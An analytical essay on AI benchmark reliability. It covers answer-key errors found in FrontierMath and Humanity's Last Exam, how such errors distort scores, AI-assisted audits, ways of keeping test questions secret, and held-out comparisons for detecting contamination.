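FrontierMath's writers had to submit notes on possible ambiguities and other ways to solve each problem. According to systems-analysis.ru, another mathematician then reviewed each problem blind. The reviewer checked that the problem was correct, clear and original, that it had only one answer, that a computer could do the necessary calculation, and that the marking script worked.

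Humanity's Last Exam asked less of its reviewers. They mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines and was hard enough, and they did not have to verify the writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. This made it possible to review 13,000 questions, but in five minutes a reviewer can notice a vague question and only rarely find a mistake in a long derivation.

The reviewer's method matters as much as the time available. Someone who reads a worked solution tends to follow its reasoning and can easily miss a minus sign that the writer also missed. Solving the problem from scratch is a much better check, but it can take as long as the original work.

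An error bounty moves this work to volunteers, who are paid only if they find an error. A modest bounty therefore does less to improve a benchmark that has few errors left. Suppose that checking one problem properly takes five hours and that a mathematician wants to earn $90 an hour. If 1 problem in 20 is faulty, the mathematician has to check 20 problems on average to find one error, so the bounty would have to be about $9,000. If 42% are faulty, about $1,070 is enough.

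The public can check only FrontierMath's sample problems. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader pointed out that a formula in the first public sample made no sense, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake.

### Early estimates for FrontierMath

Besiroglu and colleagues reported in November 2024 that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. They called this comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that 7% of problems in the original release had errors, counting fatal ambiguities as well as faults in the answer key or the marking script. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious figure.

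In a second review of 35 problems, reviewers found two wrong reference answers, six missing assumptions and two answers that were too easy to guess, according to systems-analysis.ru. Counting only the wrong answers gives an error rate of 5.7%, close to the published estimates, so Epoch AI presumably judged most of the missing assumptions to be harmless. But if the ten faults were in ten different problems, 29% of the sample was faulty.

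A missing assumption can damage a question as much as a wrong answer. The sample item about four matrices omits one, so a solver who follows the text literally is marked wrong.

The sample of 35 is also small, so two wrong answers are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%. But bad luck in choosing the sample cannot explain Epoch AI's later findings. If a third of the problems had been faulty and the reviewers had recognised every fault, the chance of finding two or fewer faulty problems in 35 would have been about 1 in 9,000. The reviewers must have overlooked some faults or treated them as minor, and probably did both.

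### The audit of 2026

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had found many more errors. The notice, on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, says the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI promised new scores after "a thorough human review". It released version 2 on 12 June, with these changes:

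| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The research-level problems in Tier 4 were no more likely to be faulty than the easier ones, which weakens the suspicion that the large bounty for Tier 4 attracted faulty problems. But the faulty problems in Tier 4 were much harder to fix. Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 there and only five of the 128 in the other tiers.

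A third of 350 is about 117, but Epoch AI changed or removed 147. Either the human reviewers found further errors or they also repaired some that were not fatal. Epoch AI did not explain in its announcements how the reviewers confirmed a flag or how many they rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how often the AI flagged an error that wasn't there.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The only more specific account is in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by a commentator, abvx. It lists lost minus signs, off-by-one counts, and correct mathematics that someone had copied wrongly into the marking code, but gives no source for this.

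It does fit with three faults that Epoch AI had documented in January 2026. One was in the marking code for a Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI re-marked the stored responses and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. Another was in the wording of a Tier 4 problem. The models had answered a different question, so Epoch AI could not use their stored responses and instead reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Each of these repairs could change a model's Tier 4 score by about two percentage points.

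The third fault was in a public problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, but the answer key gave the answer to the problem the author had meant to write.

### The same models before and after

Epoch AI says that scores on version 2 are higher "across the board" and that the ranking of the models is similar. Claude Fable 5 came top in June with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

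Digital Applied's marketing blog post *FrontierMath v2* (2026) collected two systems' Tier 4 scores on both versions, partly from a secondary leaderboard. The problem counts in this table are calculated from the percentages.

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) |

The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to three. The Google system ran without the usual computing limits in the earlier test, so its two scores are not strictly comparable.

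Digital Applied concludes that the old test had been marking correct answers as wrong. This is probably the main reason for the rise, but it may not explain all of it. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, and GPT-5.5 solved 12 more than before. The corrections alone would explain this only if GPT-5.5 solved all 12 corrected problems and kept all its earlier points.

Some of the rise may come from ordinary variation between runs or from different settings. The corrected problems may also have been unusually easy for GPT-5.5, since abvx says the model reportedly helped to find the errors.

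The blog post also calls the old error rate comparable to ImageNet's and treats the correction as routine maintenance. But Besiroglu and colleagues made that comparison when they believed the rate was 1 in 20.

### How wrong keys limit a score

A simple formula shows how much wrong keys can lower a score. Let e be the share of items whose key no correct response can match, and let a be the share of the remaining items that the model solves. The model earns nothing on the faulty items, so

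measured score = a(1 − e).

Even a perfect model, with a = 100%, cannot score more than 1 − e.

For example, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in March 2026, before the correction. Its accuracy on the sound problems is 50% divided by (1 − e), which depends heavily on the error rate:

| Assumed share of unmatchable keys | Accuracy on sound problems |
|---|---|
| 10%, Epoch AI's cautious figure | 56% |
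| One third, as flagged in May 2026 | 75% |
| 43%, as corrected or removed in June 2026 | 87% |

If the last row is right, the model failed on only about one in eight of the sound problems, but a reader who trusted the 10% figure would have thought it failed on nearly half.

The formula also explains why a bad answer key can leave rankings unchanged. It multiplies every model's score by the same number, which keeps the models in order but shrinks the gaps between them. With 43% unmatchable keys, models that solve 80% and 70% of the sound problems would score about 46% and 40%, so a real difference of ten points would appear as less than six.

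The formula fails when a model can match a faulty key. If it does so on a share m of the faulty items, its score becomes

a(1 − e) + em.

A model might match a faulty answer key by making the same mistake as the writer, by guessing what the writer of an ambiguous question meant, or by having seen the key during training. If e is the share of questions that are faulty, a score well above 1 − e therefore suggests either that many of the faults were harmless or that the model had seen the answers.

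Wrong keys on multiple-choice questions favour the weaker model. A model that picks at random among five options will match a wrong key a fifth of the time, while a model that knows the right answer will never match it. On rubric tasks, a faulty criterion usually loses a model only some of the points, so there is no single share of unmatchable items to put into the formula.

The formula also cannot predict the score after correction if the faulty items differ in difficulty from the others. Assuming that 38% of the keys are unmatchable, it gives GPT-5.5 a score of 35.4% / 0.62 = 57% on Tier 4, but the model scored 72.5% on the corrected version. With about 40 problems, chance could account for much of that difference, but the formula's result is still no more than a rough estimate.

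### A limit that was partly in the key

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve. Over many runs, the models had together solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new solutions. Epoch AI judged that the models would not get past 70%, however many times they were run. Of the remaining 30%, it attributed up to 10 percentage points to errors in the problems and the other 20 to problems that were probably too hard.

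The audit changes what these figures mean. If 43% of the problems had answer keys that no model could match, the highest possible score was 57%, the same share that the models had together solved by October 2025. That would mean they had solved practically every sound problem in the set.

Despite this match, the faulty problems and the unsolved ones were probably not exactly the same. Some faults must have been harmless enough for a model to reach the expected answer anyway, which means that some sound problems remained unsolved. But even if models had solved a quarter of the faulty problems, about three quarters of the problems that no model had solved would still have been faulty. Errors in the answer key therefore probably explain much of the levelling-off that looked like a limit of the models.

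The same doubt applies to the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times each. If the answer key is wrong, repeated failure is not good evidence that a problem is too hard for the model.

Fable 5 scored 87%, well above the old limit of 70%, but it is a newer model and took a corrected test, so its score doesn't show that Epoch AI was wrong about the models of 2025. Epoch AI had expected scores to reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

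Errors matter more as scores approach 100%. Version 2 has 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and Fable 5 failed about 37 of them. If 5% of the 285 still had a fatal error, that would be about 14 problems, or more than a third of the model's failures. An organiser who can afford only a few more checks should therefore start with the problems that the best models still fail.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

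In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientific research, reported that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam organisers' error bounty had closed four months earlier. After FutureHouse's criticism, the organisers had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported an expert disagreement rate of about 18%.

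The two figures measure different things. FutureHouse looked for published evidence against the answer key, using an AI system to search the scientific literature and human experts to check a sample of the results. The organisers asked whether specialists accepted the key. They also included health questions, so the two sets of questions differed.

One of FutureHouse's examples, a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, shows how the two methods could give different results. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. Oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases, but it is predicted to be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so calling it a noble gas is doubtful. A specialist might accept the answer as a clever classification puzzle,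 while someone searching the literature would find good reasons to reject it.

Neither percentage can be used directly as e in the formula, because a published paper may be wrong or concern slightly different conditions, and a specialist who disagrees with the key may be mistaken. Specialists may also agree with a wrong key because they share a misconception. Both sides also had an interest in the outcome, since FutureHouse was demonstrating what its AI tools could do and the organisers were defending their exam.

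About 450 of the exam's 2,500 public questions are in chemistry and biology, including medicine. About 130 of these would be faulty at an error rate of 29%, and about 80 at 18%. The difference of 50 questions is 2% of the exam, which hardly changes how to read GPT-5's score of 25.3% but would matter for a model close to the top.

The dispute covered less than a fifth of the exam, and later checks found problems elsewhere. The repairs to the physics questions by Sous raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. If unmatchable keys were the only cause, the formula would put their share at

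1 − 47.3 / 78.7 = 40%.

An audit of the whole public set, using experts and cross-checks by AI models, confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. Experts repaired another 1,143, which left 689 neither confirmed nor repaired. Some of the other 73% may still have had correct answers, because an item could fail the audit for a flaw in the question itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 47.3% in physics also suggests that models could match many of the answers that the audit did not confirm. The audit still suggests that the exam's problems went well beyond chemistry and biology.

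### AI models as auditors

The FrontierMath audit makes a strong case for using AI to look for errors. After expert review, second review and a bounty, Epoch AI's cautious estimate was that 10% of the problems had errors. Once it used AI models, it found errors in 42% within a few months. Models can attempt every problem many times and go through long calculations without getting tired, and few organisers could pay mathematicians to do that much checking.

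They also help with older tests. A preprint of December 2026 on MMLU, whose questions have been public for years, reports that the key was wrong in 63 of 69 disputed items (91%), so a dispute over an MMLU key was usually worth investigating. The disputed items are a small and unusual selection, so the 91% does not apply to MMLU as a whole. People still need to check each dispute, because automatically changing all 69 keys would have changed six that were not wrong.

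AI flags could also make error bounties cheaper. If nine in ten flags are valid and each takes five hours to check, a mathematician who wants $90 an hour needs a bounty of only about $500 per confirmed error.

The main risk is that the audit favours the models used in it. The simplest way to find suspicious answer keys is to look for items where strong models keep giving the same answer but the key has a different one. This finds only the faulty items those models can solve.

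In an invented example, a test has 100 items, 20 of them with wrong answer keys. Model A can solve 70% of the items, including 14 of the 20 with wrong keys. The organiser investigates whenever A consistently disagrees with the key. Reviewers confirm and correct those 14 errors, but the other six keys stay wrong.

- Model A scores 56 points on the sound items and 14 on the corrected ones, or 70%.
- Model B scores 56 points on the sound items and about 10 on the corrected ones, or 66%.

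The two models are equally good and had the same score before the audit. Model A now appears four points better because the organiser used its answers to choose which keys to correct. Real models' strengths overlap a good deal, so the effect would usually be smaller.

If GPT-5.5 did find many of FrontierMath's errors, the audit might have favoured OpenAI's models. But on Tier 4, Digital Applied lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 78%. The two were level on Tiers 1 to 3. These scores make a large bias unlikely, but they don't rule out one of a few points.

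An audit that looks only at items where the models disagree with the answer key also misses any wrong answer they share with it. If a particular mistake is easy to make, the question's writer and several models may all make it. Only a check that doesn't depend on the models' answers can find such errors, so an organiser still needs experts to solve a random sample of the items from scratch.

Human confirmation can also be weak, because a reviewer who sees a model's confident argument against the answer key may accept it as readily as the first reviewer accepted the writer's solution. It would be safer to show the reviewer both answers without saying which came from the model, or to ask the reviewer to solve the question independently first. The organiser should also report how many of the model's flags the reviewers rejected, since a very low number could mean either that the model was accurate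 or that the reviewers were too trusting.

As a further precaution, the organiser can publish each model's score on the corrected problems separately from its score on the unchanged ones, which requires no extra mathematical work. FrontierMath has 172 unchanged problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 31 in Tier 4. If a model that helped with the audit did much better than its rivals on the corrected problems but not on the unchanged ones, readers would have reason to suspect that the audit had favoured it.

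## Keeping the questions secret

Outsiders could not have found most of FrontierMath's errors, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems. Organisers accept that disadvantage because a question loses much of its value as a test once it is on the internet. But by the time a model answers a question, the writer, several reviewers, the company that runs the model, and perhaps a data vendor and a funder have all had the text. Any of them could leak it, and no single safeguard covers them all.

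### Writers and reviewers

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems had to sign an agreement to communicate only through the messaging app Signal. According to Scientific American, the concern was that an AI model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn from it. Signal encrypts each message on the sender's device, and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so no company in between can read it.

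The writers at the Berkeley symposium were not allowed to e-mail problems to each other. This rule helped keep the problems from other companies and the public, but OpenAI still received problems because the writers tested their drafts on o4-mini.

Humanity's Last Exam had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Phan and colleagues filtered the proposed questions by sending them all, including those they later kept private, to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three of the companies that the private set is meant to check had therefore already received its questions. The companies did not necessarily train on the questions, but OpenAI also received the answers, because its GPT-4o marked the responses. An organiser can avoid this risk by running open-weight models on its own computers as the filter, though these may be weaker than the best commercial models.

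Writers may also use their own chatbot accounts to polish wording or check a calculation. An organiser's privacy agreement with an AI company probably won't cover those accounts. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for example, excludes consumer plans from the company's strictest privacy arrangement. The organiser should therefore tell writers which tools and accounts they may use.

Organisers usually have reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement. This discourages deliberate leaks and gives them a legal claim if one occurs, but it cannot make a leaked question secret again. If several people have read the same question, it may also be impossible to prove who leaked it.

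Limiting which questions each reviewer can open also helps. Suppose 50 reviewers check 1,000 questions, 20 each. One careless reviewer could expose 2% of the test if reviewers can open only their own questions, but all of it if they work in one shared folder.

### Leaks at data vendors

In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was managing work for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including instructions, training data and files marked "confidential". Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents. If a test were stored this way, a stranger could change its answer key without anyone noticing.

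Staff can also take files with them. In September 2025 Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee, alleging that the employee had downloaded more than 100 strategy and other proprietary documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor (Bloomberg Government, *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft*, 2025). If the allegation is true, the company's rules gave it grounds to sue but did not stop the copying.

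Mercor then confirmed a breach of its own, which may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with a component that many organisations install. The attack affected thousands of firms, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

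The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, but Mercor had not confirmed the figure, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. The breach may have exposed how Mercor's clients select data, label it and plan their training (The Next Web, 2026), but this is not evidence that anyone stole test questions.

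These incidents matter for tests because vendors may keep test questions on the same systems as training data, and may hold both for several competing AI companies. A question could then get into training data without any theft if someone puts it in the wrong folder.

A vendor can reduce the risk of leaks by storing test questions separately, giving each person their own account, logging who opens each file, and deleting the files after delivery. It can also encrypt stored files, which protects them if someone copies the disk. Encryption does not help against an intruder who has stolen a reviewer's password, because the system will decrypt the files for that account.

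### The company whose model takes the test

A model can't answer a question unless it receives the text in readable form. Testing most commercial models therefore means sending every question to the company's servers through its application programming interface (API), the channel other software uses to reach the model.

The main safeguard is a zero data retention agreement. Under Anthropic's version, the company does not store the customer's prompts or the model's responses after it has returned the response, so it has no copy to train on later. Anthropic also promises never to train on any data it does retain without the customer's express permission.

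The agreement has exceptions that an evaluator could easily miss. Anthropic keeps data for 29 days if the customer submits requests in batches, and for up to 30 days if the model runs code on Anthropic's servers. It may keep content that its automated safety systems flag for up to two years. This last exception may matter most for tests of dangerous knowledge, which are the most likely to be flagged and the ones organisers most want to keep secret. Outsiders cannot inspect the company's servers, so they have to trust it to keep the agreement.

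In June 2026 the retention rules kept a leading model, Claude Fable 5, out of ARC-AGI, a well-known series of puzzle tests run by the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize. In the first two versions, the test-taker works out from a few examples how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, then applies the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize requires zero retention from every company whose model it tests. Anthropic had introduced a minimum of 30 days for Claude Fable 5 so that it could investigate misuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model rather than let Anthropic retain the questions.

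Business customers had similar objections, and Anthropic relaxed the rule in September. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until a new system was ready. That system will store the data needed for safety monitoring in cloud storage that the customer controls.

ARC Prize's *Results* now includes scores for Fable 5 on only the first two versions of the test, and for Fable 5.2 on all three. According to its documentation, Anthropic still requires 30 days' data retention for both models unless it authorises an exception, so ARC Prize presumably obtained one.

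### When one route lacks protection

An organiser can protect a test against most kinds of leak and still expose it to one. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote the questions himself, published 30 and withheld the other 112.

Epstein sent the questions to 25 of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, and switched off data collection by the providers. In October 2026 he sent all 142 questions to three Claude models through a subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has no such setting for individual requests. He admits he cannot guarantee that Anthropic will not train on the 112 held-out questions.

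He plans to test the three models again through the API service. That will make their scores more comparable with the others, but Anthropic will still have the questions. If Anthropic trained on them, its later models would have an advantage over those of competitors that never kept the questions.

Intermediaries also increase the number of companies that handle a question. Epstein's records show that three hosts, Baidu, Decart and Inceptron, served the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Counting OpenRouter, four companies handled requests for the model, and none of them developed it. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a test of office tasks such as work with spreadsheets and databases, therefore checks each route from end to end and rejects any that does not qualify for zero retention.

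Questions can also leak through the tools a model uses. A model with web search may include part of a secret question in a search query, and the search company or the websites the model visits may keep a record of it. ARC Prize turns off web search for this reason, but Epoch AI allows it on FrontierMath, which makes the test more realistic and the questions somewhat less secret.

### Keeping the answers back or moving the model

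The organiser can also send only the questions and keep the answer key on its own computers. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several older benchmarks that work this way. A company that saves the questions must work out the answers itself before it can train a model on them.

Benchmark developers can also withhold solutions from a funder, as Epoch AI does with OpenAI for 50 FrontierMath problems. This protection weakens as models improve, because a company with a model as strong as Fable 5 could probably produce most of the missing solutions itself.

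A stronger protection would prevent the company from seeing even the questions. Chen and colleagues describe TRUCE, a proposal to keep both the test data and the model's parameters confidential during a test. It uses two techniques:

- Confidential computing runs the test in a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The organiser loads the questions, the company loads the model, and only the agreed results come out.
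- Secure multi-party computation splits or encrypts the data so that two parties can calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs.

Secure multi-party computation and confidential computing both need extra computing power, and the first would probably be far too slow for the largest current models. Confidential computing is more practical, but the company must agree to run its model in a sealed environment, and both sides must trust the hardware and the software that releases the results. If that software also released the model's full reasoning, it could give away the questions.

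### Published examples and marked files

Most organisers publish a few items so that readers can judge what the test is like. Some also publish records of their test runs, which can reveal secret items because a model's reasoning often restates the question and ends with the answer. Epoch AI therefore shows FrontierMath records only for the public problems. Visitors must also solve a CAPTCHA to see the records for any of its tests. This stops many web scrapers, but it doesn't prevent a person from copying the text elsewhere.

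A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the organiser puts in each test file. If the files reach the internet, a developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on a marked document.

Canary strings work only if the developer cooperates. As Chen and colleagues point out, a company that wants to raise its scores can ignore them. Someone who copies a question into a forum post will also usually omit the string. The developer then has to search for the wording of the question itself, and small changes in wording can defeat even advanced search methods. The string can also cause false alarms, because a web page may quote it without containing any test questions.

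Encrypted files give better protection against automated collection, since a program that copies one gets only unreadable text. A milder measure is a gated file, which people must log in and accept terms to download. Neither measure stops an authorised user from posting the contents. If the organiser publishes the key or password next to the file, an AI agent that can browse the web and run code may also be able to open it.

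### Committing to the answers in advance

If the questions are secret, readers cannot tell whether the organiser changed an answer after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash can reassure them without revealing the questions.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character digest. The same file always produces the same digest, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

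For the item about four matrices, whose reference answer is 625,243,878,951, the organiser would do the following:

1. Put the question, the answer and a long random number in a file.
2. Calculate the file's digest and publish it, with the date, before testing any model.
3. Run the test and publish the scores.
4. Publish the file itself once the item is no longer in use.

Anyone can then calculate the digest of the published file. If it matches the earlier one, the organiser has not changed the question or the answer since that date.

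The random number stops people from finding the answer by trial and error. Without it, someone who knew the question could calculate a digest for every possible answer of up to 12 digits and look for the match. At a billion attempts per second, this would take

10¹² / 10⁹ = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. A random number of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which makes the search hopeless.

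Stenstrom and colleagues use SHA-256 in this way for IB². They include a digest of the tasks and answers in the plans they publish for their test runs. If someone changed an answer without recording it, the digests would no longer match.

The organisers also promise never to change an answer after seeing a tested model's response. This prevents them from favouring one company, but taken literally, it would also stop them from correcting an error that a response revealed. A published hash allows a compromise, in which the organisers correct the answer, publish a new hash and explain the change.

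Epstein suggests adding a canary string to the public questions of AusClinBench and publishing a hash of the held-out ones, so that people could check for contamination later. The hash would prove which questions he had held out and when, but not whether a model had trained on them, whether an answer is correct, or whether the evaluator used the hashed file to mark the responses.

Publishing one digest per item is better than publishing a single digest for the whole test, because readers could check a single digest only if the organiser published every item. With separate digests, the organiser can publish retired items one at a time and keep the rest secret.

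### How much to publish

Organisers divide their tests between public and secret items in very different ways.

| Benchmark | Public | Not public | Who else receives the unpublished items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | Two private sets | Companies whose models filter or take them |
| FrontierMath | 12 problems | 326 problems | OpenAI has a large part; other companies receive them in tests |
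| ARC-AGI-2 | 400 training tasks | 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks | Tested companies receive the semi-private tasks; a few trusted parties can access the private ones |
| AusClinBench | 30 questions | 112 questions | Tested companies, hosts and OpenRouter |
| IB² | Invented samples only | 128 tasks | Providers on approved routes |

Anyone can run the main test of Humanity's Last Exam and look for errors in it, but the usual score comes from questions that any developer could have trained on. Readers can see only 3.6% of FrontierMath's problems, so they have to trust Epoch AI that the rest are similar in kind and quality.

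ARC Prize divides its unpublished tasks by how far it has exposed them. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to outside companies. It acknowledges that some may leak over time, and it watches for changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores that could indicate a leak. It uses the private set for its own competition, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes that set as "theoretically free from leakage".

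The foundation can run open-source entries itself. It first checks that the program does not record the tasks or contact unknown services, then replaces the public tasks with semi-private ones. The program is not completely isolated, because it may still use outside computing services and commercial APIs. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not hand over their models this way, so the scores that attract the most attention come from the less secure set.

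Even a small risk of a leak adds up over many tests. ARC Prize's results list 38 entries from 14 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026. Suppose that each developer had a 3% chance of letting the tasks into its training data. The chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − 0.97¹⁴ = 35%.

The 3% figure is invented, and outside hosts may have run some of the open models. But the example shows why ARC Prize limits how many models it tests, partly to protect its tasks, and why it also replaces those tasks.

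### Replacing the questions

ARC Prize releases a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year. Other organisers add questions continually and test each model on questions written after its training data ends. Old leaks matter less under both approaches because the model has to answer new questions. But the organiser has to pay for new questions each time, and scores from different versions are hard to compare.

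Once a year may also be too slow. On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version in which models have to work out the rules of small games, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026. GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September, 55 days later. ARC Prize uses two set-ups for this test, so part of the rise could come from a difference in set-up. Even so, the top models can hardly score any higher, and keeping the tasks secret did not prevent that.

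A developer that knows a test's format can also prepare for it without seeing the secret tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, far above GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, because it developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, one researcher's private collection of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5 and Kimi K3. This is consistent with Anthropic having trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles but does not prove it, since the two tests may measure different abilities.

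Organisers can also use up their reserved questions too early. Stenstrom and colleagues had set aside a group of IB² tasks for later checks, but used them in their first comparison of eleven systems. They then found that four of the test's seven parts no longer separated the leading systems well, and they had no unused tasks left to confirm this with.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can let errors survive longer. Epoch AI announced the large number of errors in FrontierMath 18 months after introducing the benchmark, while FutureHouse published its criticism of the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam after only six months. The comparison is imperfect, because research-level mathematics is harder to check than much of the chemistry and biology that FutureHouse examined. Public benchmarks can contain wrong answers too, as MMLU did, but outsiders can check their questions without asking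 for permission.

Mistakes in a few of AusClinBench's hidden answers could distort models' scores. Epstein wrote the answer key himself, and no independent expert has yet reviewed it. The answer to one public question, about how long a teenager should receive preventive treatment after rheumatic fever, came from an outdated source. Nineteen of the 28 models lost the point for giving the current recommendation, and eight earned it for giving the old one. Epstein found the mistake himself and corrected it.

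Readers can check at most 30 of the questions. If one in 30 of the held-out answers were also wrong, there would be about four more errors among the 112. A single case is far too little to estimate a rate, but even two errors could matter. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, and Epstein concluded that the test could not decide whether it met his standard of 95%. If two of those 127 answers were actually wrong, it would have failed under his rule.

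Stenstrom and colleagues state the problem most directly, writing that a private collection of test material is "unfalsifiable by the reader" and that their own safeguards are not enough to solve this. The hash can show that they kept the tasks unchanged, but not that the tasks are fair or the answers correct. Readers have more reason than usual to want an outside check because all three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and some of the systems they rank belong to competitors.

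One partial solution is to publish the method, the marking code and invented sample tasks. Other researchers could then apply the method to a public collection of tasks and see whether they reach similar conclusions. That would test the method but would not show whether the scores on the secret tasks are right.

ARC Prize has an independent academic panel that reviews its testing policy, scoring and security, though not every result. The panel gives readers more assurance than the organiser's word alone, but it would have to examine the tasks themselves to find a wrong answer. ARC Prize also says that donors, some of them AI companies, get no special access to its unpublished tasks.

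A second review by outside specialists would be a more thorough check. They would sign a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate they find. A few more people could then leak the questions, but for a test with hundreds of contributors, or one that dozens of AI models have already taken, the added risk is small compared with the chance of finding a serious fault.

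## Using held-out questions to detect an unfair advantage

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's training data, but they can still look for signs that the company gained from seeing a test. They compare the model's score on items the company could have seen with its score on items it could not:

gap = score on exposed items − score on held-out items.

If the held-out questions are otherwise like the ones a company has access to, and the company gained nothing from that access, its model should score about the same on both sets. FrontierMath is the best-known example. OpenAI paid for the problems and has most of the solutions, while Epoch AI holds out the rest.

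### When the comparison is fair

The simplest way to get two similar groups is to divide the finished items at random. Epoch AI may not have done this for FrontierMath. In January 2025 it was still finalising the held-out set for Tiers 1 to 3, after OpenAI had reported a score on an earlier version of the benchmark. The held-out problems could therefore be mostly ones written late, with different writers and subjects from the rest.

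The two groups also need to be equally difficult and to contain the same share of faulty items. Suppose a model solves 60% of the sound items in both groups, but 10% of the exposed items and 20% of the held-out items have answer keys that no model could match. The model then scores 54% and 48%, a six-point gap unrelated to cheating. Such a difference in faulty items could easily arise when only the exposed items are public, because outsiders help to correct those.

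Finally, the evaluator has to use the same prompts, tools and computing budget for exposed and held-out questions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% the following April. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3, and Epoch AI says OpenAI may also have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of problems. Anyone who subtracted Epoch AI's score on held-out problems from OpenAI's score on exposed ones could have found a 15-point gap without any contamination.

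Technical failures can have the same effect. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, requests for three of the 48 problems kept failing, so Epoch marked them wrong. If all three had been among the 20 held-out problems, the failures could have lowered the held-out score by up to 15 percentage points.

### GPT-5.4 Pro on FrontierMath

In March 2026, Epoch AI published GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on both groups. The held-out group in Tiers 1 to 3 had 53 problems, more than the 50 first announced.

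| | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 points |

Epoch AI says that neither difference is statistically significant. For Tiers 1 to 3, the overall score was 50%, so the standard error of the gap (roughly, the size of gap that chance typically produces) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) = 0.076,

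or 7.6 points. The observed gap is about 1.3 standard errors. If OpenAI had no advantage, chance would still produce a gap of at least ten points, in one direction or the other, about 19% of the time (p = 0.19).

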